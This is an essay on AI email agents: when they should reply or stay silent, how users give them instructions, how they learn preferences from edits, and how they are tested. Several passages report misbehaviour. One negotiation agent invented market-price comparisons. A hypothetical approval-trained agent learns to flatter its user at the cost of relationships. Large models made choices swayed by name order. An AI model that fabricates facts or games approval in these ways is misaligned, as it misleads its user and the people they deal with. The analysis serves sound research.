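An unnecessary reply takes time to read. Giurge and Bohns cite research in which employees needed an average of 64 seconds to get back to work after dealing with new email. At that rate, a needless "Thanks!" to eight people could take up about eight and a half minutes of their combined time.

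Suppose Cs is 8, Cr is 2 and Ca is 1. Silence has a lower expected loss than asking if 8p is less than 1, so the agent should stay silent when p is below 0.125. Replying has a lower expected loss than asking if 2(1 − p) is less than 1, so the agent should reply when p is above 0.5. It should ask when p is between 0.125 and 0.5.

In a politically risky thread, an unwanted reply might cost 20 instead of 2. The agent should then keep asking until p reaches 0.95.

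| Email to Priya | p | Cr | Cost of silence | Cost of replying | Cost of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom writes "Got it, thanks" | 0.05 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1 | Stay silent |
| A colleague sends six people a plan and adds "Thoughts?" | 0.3 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1 | Ask |
| A supplier asks which day suits her for a delivery | 0.9 | 2 | 7.2 | 0.2 | 1 | Reply |
| Tom remarks to her and the director that her team was slow last spring | 0.7 | 20 | 5.6 | 6 | 1 | Ask |

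Asking Priya helps only if the question isn't too much of a burden. With the first set of losses, silence and replying both have an expected loss of 1.6 when p is 0.2. If the loss from another question would be more than 1.6, perhaps because the agent has already asked her 30 that day, the agent should never ask. It should reply when p is above 0.2 and otherwise stay silent.

The agent also has to estimate p. Given one email that got a reply and one that didn't, Yang and colleagues' best model would identify the one that got a reply about 72% of the time (chance is 50%). The past email habits of the sender and recipients alone gave 69%, while the model's estimates of whether an email contained a request, a promise or emotional words gave only 60%. A current language model would surely interpret the text better. But these figures are for predicting whether people replied, and a sender can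 expect a reply without getting one.

A more serious problem is that the rule ignores the harm a bad reply can do. Tom and the director clearly expect an answer to his original request, so p is almost 1 and the rule favors replying even in a risky thread. An agent that followed it could send "Happy to help with this!" straight away. If there is a 20% chance that the draft promises something Priya doesn't want to promise, and the damage would be 20, the rule should add an expected damage of 4 to replying, compared with 1 for asking her.

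Waiting is often better than deciding at once, because an agent can reply later but can't take a reply back. If a colleague answers the customer's question within the hour, p falls and Priya's agent can leave it alone. If nobody does, the harm from not replying grows, and the agent should weigh replying against staying silent again.

The agent also needs a plan for when Priya doesn't answer its question. LookOut made an apologetic gesture and disappeared if its user was too busy to respond. If an email agent did the same, Tom would get no reply and wouldn't know why, so the agent should remind Priya before the delay starts to matter.

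### Emails the principal never sees

When an agent triages email, a message can go unanswered without anyone deciding to ignore it. If the agent leaves a message off a checklist like Siegler's, the person it works for probably won't reply.

*Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Karim and Tan, 2026) studied how five models decide whose requests to grant. Each model played a professor who received emails asking for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV. The models approved every request when they saw one at a time, so the researchers made them choose between two people of the same academic rank who wanted the same thing but came from different countries.

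GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the person from the Global South, a group of mostly poorer countries, in 75% to 87% of cases. Two small models that can run on a laptop, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3n, did so in 30% and 15% of cases, respectively. The large models were mostly responding to national income. When both countries were equally rich, Gemini leaned slightly toward the Global South, Claude showed no clear preference and GPT-4o leaned the other way.

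The order of the names also had a large effect. Listing the person from the Global South first multiplied the odds of choosing them by 4.5. In a second experiment, the models chose among four people of different rank, and most models usually favored the PhD candidate. They chose the undergraduate in only 355 of 8,288 decisions, and in all but two of those the undergraduate was listed first.

An agent working in a real inbox has far more information than a country and a job title, and it can usually show its user both emails. But a short morning summary forces it to choose which emails to include, and the requests near the cutoff may differ very little. Who gets an answer could then depend on the order in which the emails arrived.

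People are biased too. AlDahoul and colleagues cite a field experiment in which researchers were less likely to send paywalled articles to people with Nigerian or Pakistani names than to people with German ones. But biases presumably vary from person to person, whereas a popular model could apply the same one in millions of mailboxes.

The principal should be answerable to the sender for an email that the agent read and the principal didn't, because the principal chose to let an agent sort the mail. American contract law is consistent with this. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a message can count as received once it reaches the recipient's system, even if no person knows it is there.

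Priya can take responsibility only for what she can find out, so her agent should keep a list of the emails it left out, with a reason for each, and she should check some of them now and then. Her mailbox is probably too small for her to notice that the agent tends to put junior people last. Her employer or the agent's provider would have to look for that pattern across many mailboxes.

When the agent acknowledges an email from Tom, it could also tell him that Priya hasn't seen it yet. He would then know that she isn't ignoring him and could phone her if the matter can't wait.

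## How can these wishes be put into instructions?

Priya might not want Tom to know whether she has read his email. Her agent can't reliably guess that, so she has to tell it, and she can do so in several ways.

| Method | Example | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission level | The agent may draft from her work account but not send | A firm limit on what the agent can do | What a message should say |
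| Standing rule | "Never tell people whether I've read their email" | A wish that applies to many emails | Exceptions she didn't think of |
| Note on a person | "Tom prefers a call to a long email" | How one relationship differs from the rest | Anything that has changed since she wrote it |
| Sample messages | Ten of her earlier replies to Tom | Tone, length and greetings | Her reasons for writing them that way |
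| Question before a reply | "Do you want to give Tom an answer now?" | What she wants this time | Anything the question doesn't cover |

Rules, notes and samples take time to prepare, while answering questions takes a little time with every email. People also misjudge some of their own preferences, so Priya could carefully ask for something she turns out not to want.

### Permission levels

Spark lets users choose Off, Read, Triage or Send separately for each account and each shared inbox. Someone could let the agent send from a work account, only read a personal one, and only draft replies in a support inbox for a teammate to review.

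The email app enforces the level outside the language model. If an account is at Triage and the agent tries to send an email, the app blocks it, whatever instructions the agent has received. The limit can't drop out of a long conversation, as Summer Yue's instruction to wait did, and a stranger can't override it with a cleverly worded email.

But the user has to choose one level for a whole account. Tom's request and a supplier's question about a delivery date both arrive in Priya's work inbox. At Triage she has to approve both replies, and at Send both can go out without her approval. Spark defends the Send level by arguing that for many replies, the user already made the decision when they wrote the prompt. One of its sample prompts tells the agent to reply to everyone still waiting from last week. If Tom is one of those people, that prompt doesn't specify what Priya wants to tell him.

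Software could offer finer levels of permission, such as letting an agent send email only to certain addresses. That limit would be reliable because software can check an address exactly. A limit on making promises would be less reliable, because a model would have to classify replies such as "Sounds good, March it is" as promises or not.

### The rules people wished they could write

People wanted finer control over their email long before AI agents. In *Opportunities for Automating Email Processing*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2019) asked 13 computer science students to write any email rules they could imagine. They then asked 77 people what they would want from a smart robot that organized their email. One rule would send a reminder if a recipient hadn't replied within a set number of days. Another would send a message only to people currently in the lab, "because I need a stapler".

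People can't express wishes like these with ordinary filters, which check only what is visible in a message, such as the sender, the subject and particular words. Participants wanted rules that depended on whether an email called for action, on their past dealings with the sender, or on their own circumstances, such as being on vacation. One proposed a mode for when they felt anxious or tired.

The researchers judged that 47% of the wishes in the survey couldn't be expressed in common email programs. The figure was 40% for rules that 12 students with programming skills wrote for their own inboxes over a week, and 91% for 499 email scripts on the code-sharing site GitHub, though people have little reason to write a script for something their email program already does. Park and colleagues warn that these figures don't measure how many needs go unmet, because participants may have focused on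 what their software couldn't do.

A language model removes part of the obstacle because it can read an email and judge whether the email needs action. It still can't determine who is in the lab unless someone gives it access to that information.

Some of the students' rules also had faults that better software wouldn't fix. One switched the inbox to "Concentration" mode whenever an email contained the word "important" or "deadline", but many newsletters contain those words too. Another deleted emails with "free food" in the subject if they arrived between noon and 2 pm, presumably because the student would already have eaten. The rule would also delete these emails on days when the student had missed lunch and wanted the food.

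More than half of the students' rules would have worked in their existing email programs, but they hadn't set them up there. One student complained about all the clicks and typing. Giving an agent instructions in plain language is easier, though people may still not bother until something goes wrong.

The survey had no section on tone or promises, so it can't show whether people wanted rules for either. Participants did think about recipients. Some wanted a way to show they had seen a message without sending another email, and one rule would remove an event announcement from everyone's inbox once the event was over.

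### Notes on people and sample messages

For *Administrative Assistants as Interruption Mediators* (2003), Dabbish and Baker interviewed six university assistants with a reputation for being good at their jobs, and wrote 37 rules describing how assistants decide whether to interrupt their boss. In these rules, the assistant first considers who is calling. Family members and the university's president get through at once if at all possible. The assistant assumes that a close colleague's business is important, but asks students and strangers what they want. The assistant then weighs the interruption against what the boss is doing.

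Priya could easily give an agent a similar procedure for sorting her email. Deciding who belongs in which group is harder. Dabbish and Baker think an assistant must partly learn this, because each boss deals with different people. A few notes on who belongs where could give an agent a start. The researchers hadn't yet compared their rules with assistants' actual decisions when they published them.

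Sample messages convey tone better than notes do. The model in HR Simulator that couldn't write curt emails managed it once it had examples. Samples would also help if Priya struggled to describe how she writes to Tom, as she might. But an agent can copy too much from a sample. If the sample shows Priya turning Tom down because two people were off sick, the agent might give him the same excuse again.

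### Asking before each reply

A user can let the agent ask questions instead of trying to foresee every case. ResQ, a tool from Miura and colleagues, asks about every point in an incoming email that needs a reply. It offers a choice of answers, and users can add their own. In one test email, an employee's superiors ask them to take charge of the company's fixed assets, and ResQ might ask the employee whether they are willing.

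In the controlled experiment, each of the 12 participants answered 18 emails, six with ResQ, six with a tool that needed written prompts and six by hand. ResQ took the least effort, but people felt less in control and less like the author than with either alternative. They also felt more distant from the other person when using ResQ than when writing by hand, but the difference between ResQ and the prompt-based tool was not statistically significant. One participant "barely thought about the counterpart". Eighteen outside readers didn't reliably find the senders who used ResQ kinder or more likable than those who wrote by hand.

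In the eight field-study interviews the researchers analyzed, people differed on how close they felt to those they emailed. One felt close to a museum's staff because they exchanged quick replies. Another, a student, thought her exchanges with a professor had become superficial, and sometimes couldn't remember what they had been about when the professor asked. She had also stopped putting off replies to long emails, and found that people gave her more work as a result. Priya, who doesn't want other departments to routinely send her team their chores, might not welcome the extra work.

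ResQ draws its questions from the incoming email, so they cover what the sender wants to know. For Tom's email, the tool would probably ask whether Priya's team can take over the reporting job from March. She could type "not yet" as her own answer, but nothing would remind her that the director will read the reply. An agent working for Priya should also ask questions from her side, such as "Do you want to commit to this now?"

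*Content-Driven Local Response* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested a different design for phones. Users tap a sentence in the email they have received and respond to it, either in their own words or by picking a suggestion. They can then edit the responses into a full reply, with or without AI. Each of 126 people answered nine invented emails, three this way, three with a tool that wrote the whole reply, and three by hand. The researchers gave participants facts to include, such as a date when they were busy, but didn't give these to the model.

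| | By hand | Sentence by sentence | Whole reply by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per email | 3.2 minutes | 3.0 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Average keystrokes | 322 | 175 | 147 |
| Replies missing a key fact | 13% | 23% | 18% |
| People who liked it best | 5 | 55 | 62 |

Responding sentence by sentence saved typing but not a significant amount of time. People felt less in control with either AI tool than when writing by hand, and ratings of control didn't differ significantly between the two tools. But people who preferred the sentence design were more likely to mention control when explaining their choice. Zindulka and colleagues didn't measure how close people felt to the recipient.

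The missing facts are more worrying. The sentence design lets people say what they want, but 83% of the time they responded by accepting a suggestion, usually without having typed anything to guide it. When people had either tool generate a full reply without any input, 49% of the replies left out a key fact. The participants were paid and had no real recipient, so people are probably more careful with their own email, but asking for a decision still doesn't guarantee that they make one.

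The model also tended to suggest positive answers, so the researchers had it offer two replies that accepted, two that declined and two that were neutral. Otherwise, Priya might have seen several ways of saying yes to Tom.

### Why the instructions are never complete

However Priya gives her instructions, some situation will arise that they don't cover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this problem to that of incomplete contracts, which economists and lawyers have studied for decades. A complete contract would specify what happens for every action in every situation, but real contracts hardly ever do. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

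The paper is mainly about reward functions, the scoring rules that researchers use to train some AI systems, but most of its reasons apply to written instructions too. Priya can't think of everything, and even if she could, writing it all down would take too long. If ten yes-or-no facts could affect her reply to Tom, they could combine in 1,024 ways. Many of those combinations call for the same reply, but she would have to work out which ones. She can't describe some of her wishes precisely, such as sounding friendly without sounding eager. She may leave a question open on purpose until she knows the budget, and she may keep some things to herself, such as her worries about the director.

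Precise instructions can also lead an agent to neglect vague ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who argued that paying teachers by test scores could draw effort away from things harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. Similarly, an agent told to answer every email within two hours and to "be careful about commitments" might meet the deadline by being less careful.

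People manage with incomplete contracts because they fill the gaps. Suppose someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room, and there is a vase in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase anyway. She knows that most people would consider breaking it wrong, and that she could lose money, her job or her good name. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system needs to be able to work out what the people around it would condemn. They don't think a fixed list of norms would solve the problem, because the right action varies. If the boxes hold medical equipment for badly injured patients, for example, nobody may care about the vase, unless the patients consider it sacred.

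Current language models have learned far more about such norms than the robot in this example, and one would probably go around the vase. But general norms are a poor guide to Priya's case. Most people think a colleague's request deserves a helpful answer, so an agent that falls back on ordinary courtesy is likely to write "Happy to help with this!" The agent needs information about what counts as a promise in Priya's office and what she could lose by making one.

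Lawyers often use broad standards to cover gaps. *Law Informs Code* (2022), which also treats a person's goal for an AI system as a kind of contract, gives "material" and "reasonable" as examples. Priya could tell her agent to check with her before agreeing to anything that adds materially to her team's work. This would cover requests she hasn't imagined, but the agent would have to judge what is material.

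### How human assistants fill the gaps

Secretaries have long worked from instructions like these. In *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (1983), Suchman observed that designers of office systems knew that procedures mattered but tended to ignore the work people did to carry them out.

In her 1977 book *Men and Women of the Corporation*, the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter found that secretaries had loose job descriptions, that bosses had arbitrary authority over them, and that they earned rewards mainly for loyalty and devotion, according to a review in The Texas Observer (1977). She also wrote that secretaries much preferred to work for particular bosses, a sentence quoted in Improbable Research's *For a secretary, to be handled by and bound to particular bosses* (2006). If a job is largely whatever one boss wants, an assistant can probably learn it only by working for that boss. This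 is a poor model for human employment, since the same secretaries had little chance of promotion, but it suggests that an agent would need to remember the person it works for from one day to the next.

For *A Collaborative Assistant for Email*, Gruen, Sidner and colleagues watched managers and assistants at a large American technology company in the late 1990s. Many senior executives had their assistants print out their email and go through it with them, page by page, at a daily meeting. The executive asked questions, dictated some replies and corrected others that the assistant had prepared. Assistants also volunteered information, such as where a sender worked. These meetings would have given assistants many chances to hear what their bosses thought about real messages.

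The researchers then had people handle email by talking to a researcher who shared control of the screen. People mostly gave low-level commands when asked to pretend that this helper was a computer, and were much more likely to explain their goals when told to treat it as a human. People are more used to talking to computers now, but anyone who still treats an agent like an email filter will probably leave out the goal, which the agent most needs when the instructions don't cover a case.

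Some assistants learn without much contact with the boss. *Working Together Inside an Emailbox* (Muller and Gruen, 2005) describes a company that published email addresses for several of its top executives but had a single clerical worker read all the messages. She had no formal training, and she and her managers seemed to have worked out her duties over time. She mostly passed messages to the right department, which depends much less on knowing what an executive would want to say.

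None of these studies measured how quickly assistants learned or how often they guessed wrong. Erickson, Danis and Kellogg noted that researchers had almost entirely overlooked secretaries, even though secretaries are the most obvious model for a computer assistant. Human assistants also have information that an agent may lack. For example, the assistants Dabbish and Baker interviewed looked through the boss's door to see whether it was a good time to interrupt.

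### Instructions for the reply to Tom

If Priya decided to write everything down, her instructions might look like this:

- I want Tom to feel that I've taken his request seriously, and the director to see that I answer promptly. I haven't decided whether to take the job.
- Reply today and keep the director copied in. Don't add or remove anyone.
- Tell Tom that I can't give him an answer yet and that he'll have one by the 20th. We should know the budget by the 15th.
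- Don't say or suggest that my team will take the job, even on conditions. Asking for details "so we can plan" would sound like a yes.
- Don't give the budget or anything else as the reason. If he asks why, leave that to me.
- Offer him a call on Thursday. Don't ask in writing why he copied the director.
- Be friendly but brief, like the three emails to him that I've attached.
- Leave out his department's audit and anything else he told only me.
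- Show me the draft before it goes.

A good agent could turn this into "Hi Tom, thanks for asking us about this. I can't give you an answer yet, but you'll have one by the 20th. Are you free for a call on Thursday? Best, Priya."

The instructions are about five times as long as the email, so Priya would have saved time by writing it herself. But the lines about recipients, promises and confidences would make good standing rules for most of her email.

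Suppose the director replies to both of them while Priya is in a meeting. The director says there is money for two more people on her team and asks whether she sees any problem with starting in March.

The agent can still follow every line, but the email it has prepared is now a bad response. "I can't give you an answer yet" would look as if Priya hadn't read the director's message or was stalling. The agent might see that the budget is no longer in doubt and conclude that she would now say yes, but that could be wrong too. She is also worried about her team's standing, which she left out of the instructions because she didn't want it in writing.

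The ban on promises still protects Priya, but the instruction to offer an answer by the 20th has become harmful. The ban remained useful because it left the decision to her, though prohibitions won't always outlast other instructions. The last line also helps if she sees the director's message before she approves the draft. If she had let the agent send the email itself, it might have gone out a minute after the director wrote.

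She could add a rule that the agent must stop if anyone else replies first. That would work here, but not if the director gave her the same news in the corridor. A rule to stop whenever something important changes would cover more cases, as long as the agent can tell what is important. Here it only needs to hold the draft and send a message to her phone: "The director has offered you two more people. Do you still want to wait until the 20th?"

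## How can an agent learn these wishes from what people do?

Priya could write fewer instructions if her agent learned from things she does anyway, such as correcting its drafts. Behavior can also reveal wishes that people describe badly, though in Lai and colleagues' study, behavior predicted people's choices only slightly better than their stated priorities did.

### Learning from edits

In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) proposed PRELUDE, a framework for learning from corrected drafts. The agent writes a draft, the user edits it, and the agent receives a penalty equal to the edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the draft into the final version. The agent's goal is to keep the total penalty low over many emails.

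Their method, CIPHER, leaves the language model unchanged and stores what it learns as short descriptions in ordinary words. For each new email it works like this:

1. The software finds the most similar past tasks in its records and retrieves the preference it stored with each.
2. The model merges these into one description, such as "informal, short, no closing", and writes a draft to fit it.
3. The user edits the draft or leaves it alone.
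4. If the edit distance is above a set threshold, the model compares the two versions and describes the preference that would best explain the changes. Otherwise it keeps the description it started with.
5. The software stores the description with the new task.

Users can read these descriptions and correct them, which they couldn't do if the learning had changed the numbers inside the model.

Gao and colleagues tested this on 200 emails, with GPT-4 simulating a user who wanted, for example, informal emails to friends and structured, respectful reports to superiors. When the agent did not learn, the simulated user changed an average of 156 tokens per email. The average fell to 42 with the best version of CIPHER, and to 9 when the agent was given the true preferences from the start.

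Yet that version's descriptions matched the right kind of email only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The measure is crude because it only compares wording, but the result suggests that an agent can save its user a lot of editing without understanding much about why the user makes those edits.

Edit distance also treats all words alike. If Priya changes "We can do this" to "We can't do this", she replaces one word. If she changes "Best" to "Kind regards", she replaces one word and adds another. An agent that only tried to reduce edits would have more reason to learn her sign-off than to learn when she says no.

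### How an edit can teach the wrong lesson

Suppose Priya deletes "Happy to help with this!" from the draft to Tom because she doesn't know whether the budget will cover the job. She is in a hurry, so she misses "so we can plan for March" and sends the rest.

If deleting five words is enough to pass the threshold, the agent looks for an explanation, sees that a cheerful sentence is gone, and writes "Prefers a neutral, businesslike tone with Tom." Neither version of the email mentions the budget. Two weeks later Tom lends Priya an analyst for a day, and the agent drafts "Thank you for the analyst's time. Regards, Priya." She finds this a little stiff, but she is late for a meeting and sends it unchanged. CIPHER keeps its description when a draft needs no edits, so it now stores the same mistake a second time. The next search for similar emails can find two records favoring a cold tone.

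A careful model could do better, because Priya kept "thanks for reaching out", which someone who disliked warmth would probably have cut too. The model might start with odds of 3 to 1 that the deletion was about tone. If a person who dislikes warmth would keep that phrase 20% of the time, and a person avoiding a promise would keep it 90% of the time, the odds fall to 2 to 3. That is a good reason to ask her before storing anything. But she also overlooked "so we can plan for March", which someone avoiding a promise should have cut, and this is evidence that the deletion was about tone after all.

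### What later work improved

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training a model on edits. A model can learn to copy the edited version, or learn only that the edited version is better than the draft. It can also learn to reduce edit distance directly, a method the paper analyzes mathematically but doesn't test.

Copying makes sense if users fix everything they dislike. Misra and colleagues also simulated "weak" users, who fix only some of it, as Priya did. They trained models on 10,000 email tasks edited by weak users, then measured how much a thorough user would still change. The edits were 49% of the draft's length with no training, 45% with copying and 34% with comparison. In Priya's case, copying would teach the model that "so we can plan for March" is fine. Comparison would teach it only that the email is better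 without "Happy to help with this!" That does less harm, but it still doesn't teach the model her reason.

Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, objected to learning from edits because a draft influences the person who edits it, and because people may leave a draft unedited whether it is excellent or just passable. Their method, PROSE, learns from text the user wrote without a draft. The model writes its own version, compares it with the user's, revises its description of the user's preferences and tries again. Then it splits the description into parts and drops any part that the user's other writing doesn't support.

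PROSE averaged about 73 on a scale where 0 means writing with no knowledge of the preferences and 100 means writing with the true ones. CIPHER, adapted to the same samples, averaged about 40. Showing the model the samples scored about 84, and combining them with PROSE scored 88. The check against other writing added less than two points. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues explain that the parts it removed rarely contradicted what the user wanted. The check could matter more for Priya, because "prefers a businesslike tone" does contradict her earlier emails to Tom.

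Most of this evidence comes from simulated users, and real people are harder to learn from. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran similar experiments with GPT-4o as the user and then with 30 people, who edited summaries for children or busy managers. The drafts improved after a single edit from the simulated user, but showing the model people's earlier edits brought no significant improvement. A method that kept a running list of preferences seemed to improve with people, but Gröner and Chiou distrust that result because the people in that group mostly just cut sentences.

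The running list left out details the model needed. In one case the model correctly noted that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but it didn't record the lengths, so later summaries were no shorter. It also recorded little about what people had removed or why. The experiment was small, used an older model and excluded more than half of those who completed it. So newer systems may well do better, but they will still have users who don't explain themselves.

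### Learning from sent mail

An agent can also learn from Priya's years of sent email, even before she has corrected any drafts. *Panza* (Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that learns a person's style from their sent email and can run on an ordinary laptop. A language model first turns each old email into an instruction that might have produced it, such as "Write an email to Joanne to set up a meeting on Wednesday." Further training then teaches the model to produce the original email from that instruction. When writing a new email, the assistant can also look up similar old ones.

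Panza, a model given extra training on a person's emails, needed fewer than 100 of them to imitate that person convincingly. In a small test, people who knew the author found 28% of Panza's emails suspicious, compared with 24% of the author's real emails and 64% of those from a model without the extra training. With only 25 emails of each kind, the difference between Panza and the real author could easily be chance. Nicolicioiu and colleagues warn that a criminal with a few leaked emails could imitate someone in the same way.

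Later work shows that models still can't always match a person's style. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models given samples of a person's writing could partly imitate that person in email and news, but struggled with the looser style of blogs and forums. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) added a second model that criticizes each draft. On 27 test emails, this raised a standard measure of similarity to the real email only slightly, from 0.257 to 0.265.

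Even a perfect match in style wouldn't give an agent Priya's judgment. Suppose she wrote to Tom last spring, "Sure, we can take that on." Panza's method would turn this into an instruction like "Tell Tom that the team will take the job." The model would learn how Priya says yes but not how she decides to, because the instruction already contains the decision. This fits Nicolicioiu and colleagues' own results, in which models trained on different people expressed any one user's instructions about equally well and differed mainly in style.

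A developer could instead train the model on Tom's incoming emails and Priya's replies, so that it had to predict her decisions too. It might then learn that she usually agrees to what Tom asks. But when she agreed last spring, she had two analysts with nothing to do, which neither Tom's email nor her reply mentioned. The model could therefore agree to a request that she would refuse. If it imitates her well, the mistake is worse, because Tom has less reason to suspect that she didn't make the decision herself.

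### Practicing with someone who wants something else

Neither edits nor old emails show an agent what happens when the other person pushes back. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue that training models to be agreeable makes them poor representatives, because they reveal private information without being asked and give way at the first resistance. In the researchers' training method, SocialRL, a small model negotiates repeatedly with simulated counterparts. The model gets one score at the end of each negotiation, and the training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

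There are six kinds of negotiation. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1 for the small model before and after training on each one, with a much larger OpenAI model for comparison.

| Negotiation | What the two sides settle | Before | After | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | Who gets which books, hats and balls | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| CaSiNo | Who gets food, water and firewood on a camping trip | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
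| Craigslist | The price of a secondhand item | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Job Interview | Salary, holiday and three other terms | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Calendar | A meeting time | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Marketplace | A purchase price, with each side's limit secret | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

Hua and colleagues also trained a single model on all six. It averaged 0.627, about the same as GPT-4.1 (0.625) but well below GPT-5.5 (0.708). Skill in one negotiation didn't always carry over to another. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.17 to 0.49, but training on Calendar lowered the Job Interview score from 0.48 to 0.31. The skill may not carry over to Priya's inbox at all.

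Calendar is the closest to her work. Its score considers only the times when both people are free, and only how much the agent's own principal likes them:

score = (value of agreed time − value of worst time) / (value of best time − value of worst time)

If Priya values Tuesday at 0.9, Wednesday at 0.55 and Friday at 0.2, a Wednesday meeting scores (0.55 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.5. The other person's preferences are the reverse of Priya's, so the agent gets the maximum score of 1 for the time that person likes least.

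The training taught the agent that reaching an agreement can still be a failure. A version trained only on Marketplace arranged a meeting in 92% of Calendar games but got its principal's favorite time in 16%. After Calendar training, the agent arranged a meeting in 74% of games and got the favorite time in 38%. A manager might like that tradeoff when dealing with a pushy vendor, but she would probably not want about a quarter of her meetings with colleagues to fall through.

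The agent also learned to keep its price limit or budget private. Before training, 62% of its opening messages in Marketplace revealed this information, and afterwards almost none did. Priya would welcome that, since she doesn't want the agent to discuss her reasons with Tom. She would be less happy that in Craigslist the agent began to cite market prices it had no information about. After a first stage of training on example negotiations, 29.6% of its messages mentioned market price comparisons, up from 3.7%. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the agent invented some of them and treat this as a limitation. A score that depends only on the final price does not penalize the agent for inventing comparisons.

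The score also covers only the current negotiation. Suppose hard bargaining gains Priya 0.3 today but makes Tom less generous, so she loses 0.05 in each of their next ten dealings. Her later losses total 0.5, which leaves her worse off overall, but SocialRL would reward the 0.3. In the two games about sharing items, the score uses a fair and efficient split as a reference point, but an agent still scores higher if it takes more than its share of that split.

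### Approval now, consequences later

Priya approves or corrects a draft within seconds, but the draft's effect on Tom's trust may take weeks to appear, and Tom probably won't mention it. Edit distance measures only Priya's effort, so it misses this effect.

An agent trained on Priya's approval could therefore learn to write drafts that please her but harm the relationship. Suppose it can answer requests eagerly or cautiously. She sends 90% of the eager drafts unchanged but only 70% of the cautious ones, because the cautious ones make her stop and think. If each unchanged draft earns one point, eager drafts average 0.9 and cautious ones 0.7, so training favors eagerness. Suppose also that one eager draft in ten contains a promise she later has to withdraw, and that each withdrawal should subtract 5 points. Eager drafts would then average 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, well below the cautious ones, but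 training still favors eagerness because the score omits withdrawn promises.

A draft can also please Priya by taking her side. If Tom criticizes her team in front of the director, she may enjoy approving a reply that lists everything his department got wrong, and the agent would record her approval as a success.

Data on Tom's later behavior would help less than it seems. Suppose he normally agrees to 60% of Priya's requests, but to only 50% after a run of brisk emails. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, someone would need to observe about 385 normal requests and 385 that followed brisk emails. If Priya asks Tom for something twice a month, that would take 32 years. A company could pool data from thousands of users and find out much sooner whether brisk emails do harm on average, but not whether Tom minds them.

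### Emails that Priya wisely doesn't send

If Priya answers Tom's email by phone, her mailbox shows an email without a reply, just as it would if she had forgotten him. Her sent folder contains only the emails she decided to write, so an agent that learns from it will rarely see a good reason for not writing.

PRELUDE cannot record such decisions either, because every round ends with a finished text. If the software treated a discarded draft as one that Priya had edited down to nothing, it would record a large edit and might infer that she likes short emails. Patel and colleagues' silent token gives a model a way to say nothing, but the model still needs examples of when to use it, and only someone who knows about the phone call can tell that sending nothing was right in this case.

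### What could help

The simplest remedy is to ask why someone made an edit. In CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people marked the passages they liked or disliked in a response and said why, and a model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Training on these small steps worked better than training on choices between two whole responses. When Priya deletes "Happy to help with this!", her agent could ask, "Was it the tone or the promise?" She could answer with one tap and wouldn't have to mention the budget. But she won't want to answer thirty times a day, so the agent should ask only when the possible explanations would lead it to write different emails.

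Developers could also limit what an agent may learn without asking. The agent could learn greetings and email length from Priya's edits alone, but she would need to confirm anything it inferred about promises, recipients or when not to reply. This wouldn't have prevented the mistake about warmth unless changes in tone also required her confirmation.

To learn about later consequences, the agent could ask Priya after a month whether she had to take back anything it wrote. That would catch broken promises, but not goodwill she has lost without noticing. Asking Tom would be more direct, though he may be too polite to complain, and few colleagues would enjoy rating each other's emails. He also has his own interests, so at least until the budget fell short, he would probably give top marks to "Happy to help with this!"

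Simulated colleagues could remember earlier dealings, so an agent that bargained too hard with one would fare worse with that colleague in the next round. Researchers would then have to decide how long a simulated Tom holds a grudge, and the agent would learn to deal with the simulated Tom, who may be more forgiving than the real one.

All of these methods become less reliable as Priya delegates more. Once her agent writes most of her email, her sent folder mostly shows how the agent writes. If the agent guesses that she prefers a businesslike tone and checks her recent messages to Tom, it will find plenty of support because it wrote them. Her email software should therefore label the messages she wrote without the agent's draft, and the agent should learn her style only from those. She may have to keep writing a few messages herself.

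## How can anyone check that an agent serves these wishes?

Suppose Priya keeps writing some of her own email, and her agent learns from it. She won't know whether it has learned why she avoids promises until it answers a request like Tom's. She could find out sooner with a test, but most published tests measure whether an agent finishes a task or keeps a secret, which is only part of what she wants from her reply.

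### Finishing the task

*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) contains 206 office scenarios for comparing agents. Each agent works in an invented mailbox of 65 messages, set at Enron. It gets one request, such as sorting email into folders by project, and up to 15 rounds to carry it out.

The researchers grade the result in two ways. They wrote 258 fixed checks, small programs that look for something exact, such as a folder with the right name. They also wrote 211 rubrics, which are grading instructions for a judge model that gives a score from 0 to 1. If a scenario has both:

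score = ½ × fixed-check score + ½ × rubric score

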